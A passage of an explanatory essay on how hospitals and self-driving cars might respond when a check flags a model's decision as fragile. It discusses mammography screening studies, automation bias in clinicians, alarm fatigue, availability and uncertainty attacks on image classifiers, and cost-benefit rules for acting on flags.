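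Most flagged decisions would be correct. One of these models classifies 88.6% of photographs correctly, so it gets 114 of every 1,000 wrong. Even if the check flagged all 114, 269 of the 383 flags per 1,000 photographs, or 70%, would be on correct answers. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, at most one flag in about 3,800 would come from an attack.

### Sending flagged scans to someone else

A hospital could repeat the scan, run a second model or ask a doctor. A new scan would remove any change someone made to the first file, but it may expose the patient to more radiation. If the patient's anatomy puts the scan near the decision boundary, the check will probably flag the new scan too. A second model is quick, but a transfer attack may also fool it, and models trained on similar scans may make the same mistakes.

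Referring flagged inputs to a doctor can reduce doctors' work if they previously checked every case, or add to it if the AI previously worked alone. Katz and colleagues expect their monitor to relieve human experts because they compare it with having experts examine every output. Breast cancer screening in Europe is similar because two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested selective prediction there, in which the model answers only when it is confident and leaves the rest to people. They used 41,469 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists would have needed to read 61.9% of them, as Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports. Together, the model and radiologists found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, which Healthcare in Europe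 describes as similar to standard double reading.

Referring 62% of cases reduced the radiologists' work by more than a third, but referring even 38% would add work in a clinic where the model had been deciding alone.

Referring too few mammograms to radiologists means missing cancers. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* estimates the effect from 122,969 past Norwegian examinations, which a model had scored from 1 to 10 for suspicion. If radiologists read only those scoring 6 or more, they would read half as many, and the detection rate would fall only from 0.61% to 0.60%. If they read only those scoring 10, the rate would fall to 0.53%, or about 100 fewer cancers detected.

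The best evidence from live use comes from a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). It compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used a model to 201,079 women whose radiologists did not. The study was observational because the radiologists chose when to use the model. Radiologists using the model read each mammogram first. An alert marking the area to look at appeared only if they found nothing suspicious but the model rated the images highly suspicious.

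Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts shown. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the model and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with the model.

A flag for fragility would be much harder to use than the German alert, which appeared in 0.9% of examinations. The median reading time for examinations that triggered the alert was 99 seconds, so reading the flagged ones among 1,000 examinations would take about 15 minutes. At the same speed, 383 flagged examinations would take ten and a half hours. The radiologist would also have no marked area to inspect and would know only that a small change could alter the model's answer.

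Selective prediction can also look better than it is when the model keeps only easy cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) reports that accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the model kept only the 25% it was most confident about. Experts would have had to review the other 75%, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept.

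*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) found that deferring the least confident 30% of liver-scan cases to doctors cut complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. But the model had marked no tumour in 22 of the 35 deferred cases, so a simple rule could have caught them. Two thirds of the 35 involved less than 5 millilitres of tumour, which suggests that doctors would mostly receive cases with small, easily overlooked tumours.

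### When doctors know that the model has withheld its answer

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that doctors who receive no answer from the model decide as they would without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in an online study of 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

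The clinicians judged the first three cases without a model. For the other six, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all the model's predictions or only those likely to help. In place of each withheld prediction, the second group saw a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers these withheld predictions.

| Treatment decisions | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
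|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions removed the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without a model. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% was not.

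Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

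A real check would probably do worse than the one Jabbour and colleagues tested. They used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A check for fragility would withhold mostly correct predictions, which would deprive doctors of useful help. A hospital might avoid some of the harm by having doctors decide before they learn what the model predicted or whether the check flagged the input, much as the German radiologists did.

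### Alarm fatigue

At a bedside, a flag would compete with many existing alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital that found an average of 350 alerts per bed per day. It also cites a week-long study of one intensive care unit, where 68% of 2,176 alarms were false and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment. Counts vary widely between units. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary care unit, or 10.6 an hour.

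Suppose a heart monitor classifies a new segment of the trace every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. If the check flagged 38% of these segments, it would add about 3,300 flags per bed per day, more than nine times the Johns Hopkins average. Most of the flags would be technically correct, because the decisions were fragile, but a nurse would regard nearly all of them as false alarms because the patients would need no attention.

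Staff who hear too many alarms respond late or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a 2005–2006 survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 78% said that nuisance alarms reduced trust and led clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal, that an American accreditation body reported for 2009 to 2012. A per-input check that sounded an alarm for every fragile decision could therefore make patients less safe, even if every alarm was correct. A hospital could list the flags for later review and sound an alarm only if the fragility persisted and the alternative answer would call for urgent treatment.

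### Flags in a moving car

A car has to respond within a fraction of a second, usually without a person available to review the input. It can wait for more frames, compare the camera with other sensors, slow down, or alert the driver to take over. As a last resort, it can stop in the safest place it can reach (a minimal-risk stop).

Waiting for more frames is usually the least disruptive response. If the check flagged 38% of frames independently of one another, only about one second in two million would pass without a flag, so a car that braked at each flag would brake constantly. Engineers could instead require several flagged frames in a row before the car responds. If they required ten frames, or a third of a second, the rule would still trigger by chance four or five times an hour. If they required 20, it would trigger by chance about once in 3,300 hours, but a car at 30 mph would travel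 9 metres while it waited.

Real frames are not independent. A pedestrian who is hard to recognise in one frame will probably be hard to recognise in the next, so long runs of flags would be much more common than in this calculation. Engineers would have to measure how often these runs occur on recorded drives. They would also have to count flags separately for each object, since ten flags on one pedestrian matter more than one flag on each of ten parked cars. If a car remembers the signs it has seen, one robust detection of a sign may be enough for it to ignore flags on other frames of that sign.

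A car can check some flagged camera inputs against other sensors. Radar can confirm that something solid is ahead even if a pattern has confused the camera, but it cannot read a speed limit sign. The car could look up the speed limit on a stored map, but the map may be out of date.

Braking in response to a flagged input is also risky. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. A driver who must suddenly take over may not have been watching the road. Drivers may also switch the system off after many needless stops, as hospital staff do with alarms.

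### Attackers who only want to cause flags

Some attackers may want to overload the fallback by triggering flags, which takes a smaller change to the input than getting a wrong answer does. Suppose an image has an input margin of 12/255 and an exact check flags any image with a margin of 8/255 or less. An attacker needs a change of 4/255 to trigger a flag, compared with about 12/255 to flip the decision and more than 20/255 to get a wrong answer past the check.

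Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (also circulated as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*), showed that an attacker can prepare an availability attack during training. They made networks behave normally until a small white patch appeared in the image, after which a certification program could rarely prove the decision robust. In one test, the attacker controlled the training of a digit-reading network. At a budget of 0.04, the program could certify 95.6% of ordinary digits but only 10.5% of digits with the patch. Adding bad training data equal to 1% of the original set also worked, though much less well at the largest budgets. The defences they tried had little or no effect.

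Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a sticker that makes a traffic sign impossible to certify, so that every car that detects the sign prompts its driver to take over. In a hospital, the extra work would fall on the staff. If they can handle flags on 38% of scans and an attacker raises the share to 100%, they would have 2.6 times as much work as they can handle, and urgent scans could wait behind harmless ones. An operator can watch for sudden rises in the flag rate, but the fallback must still handle the extra load or fail safely when it can't.

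An attacker can also mislead a system about which answers to trust. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows that altering photographs can make networks less confident in correct answers and more confident in wrong ones, without changing any of the answers. After the strongest attack on one network, about 20% of its most confident answers were wrong. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice that the system was sending correct answers to people for review and acting on wrong ones.

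These changes were smaller than ordinary attacks need because the images did not have to cross a decision boundary. However, the attacker had to know the correct answers, which makes a large-scale attack harder. Galil and El-Yaniv targeted confidence scores. An exact input margin would be harder to disturb, because changing an image by 4/255 without flipping the decision can change its margin by at most 4/255. The logit margin has no such limit in general, so it may be easier to manipulate.

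### When a flag is worth acting on

An operator should act on a flag when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of the fallback:

$$p\,r\,H > C.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the flagged decision would cause harm, $r$ is the share of that harm the fallback would prevent, $H$ is the size of the harm, and $C$ is the cost of the fallback, including any harm it causes.

In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to read mammograms without a radiologist. One in 200 of its flagged "no cancer" answers is wrong, a radiologist would correct 80% of those errors, and each missed cancer does harm valued at $100,000. Review then avoids an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $400 of harm per flag. If each review costs $30, including the cost of needless recalls, the clinic should review every flagged scan. If a radiologist already reads each scan independently, perhaps only one flagged "no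 cancer" answer in 10,000 would still be wrong after that reading, and another reader would catch half of those errors. Review would then avoid only $5 of harm per flag, which is less than its $30 cost.

Even if the clinic doesn't know how often attacks occur, it can calculate the error rate at which review pays for itself. If the model would otherwise read the scan alone, that rate is $30 / (0.8 × $100,000), or about one wrong answer in 2,700. If unflagged answers are also wrong more often than that, a radiologist should read those scans too, and the flag doesn't affect the decision.

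For a car, the table compares easing off the accelerator with braking hard. The numbers are invented. They are crashes per billion occasions, with every crash treated as equally severe.

| What the car has detected | Crashes if it carries on | Easing off: avoided / caused | Braking hard: avoided / caused | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 1 | 0.5 / 10 | 0.9 / 1,000 | Carry on |
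| Ten flagged frames in a row | 100 | 50 / 10 | 90 / 1,000 | Ease off |
| Ten flagged frames, and radar detects an obstacle that the camera model does not | 1,000,000 | 500,000 / 10 | 900,000 / 1,000 | Brake hard |

With these numbers, braking for a single flagged frame would cause about 1,100 crashes for each one it prevented. Braking becomes worthwhile only when radar provides evidence beyond the flag itself.
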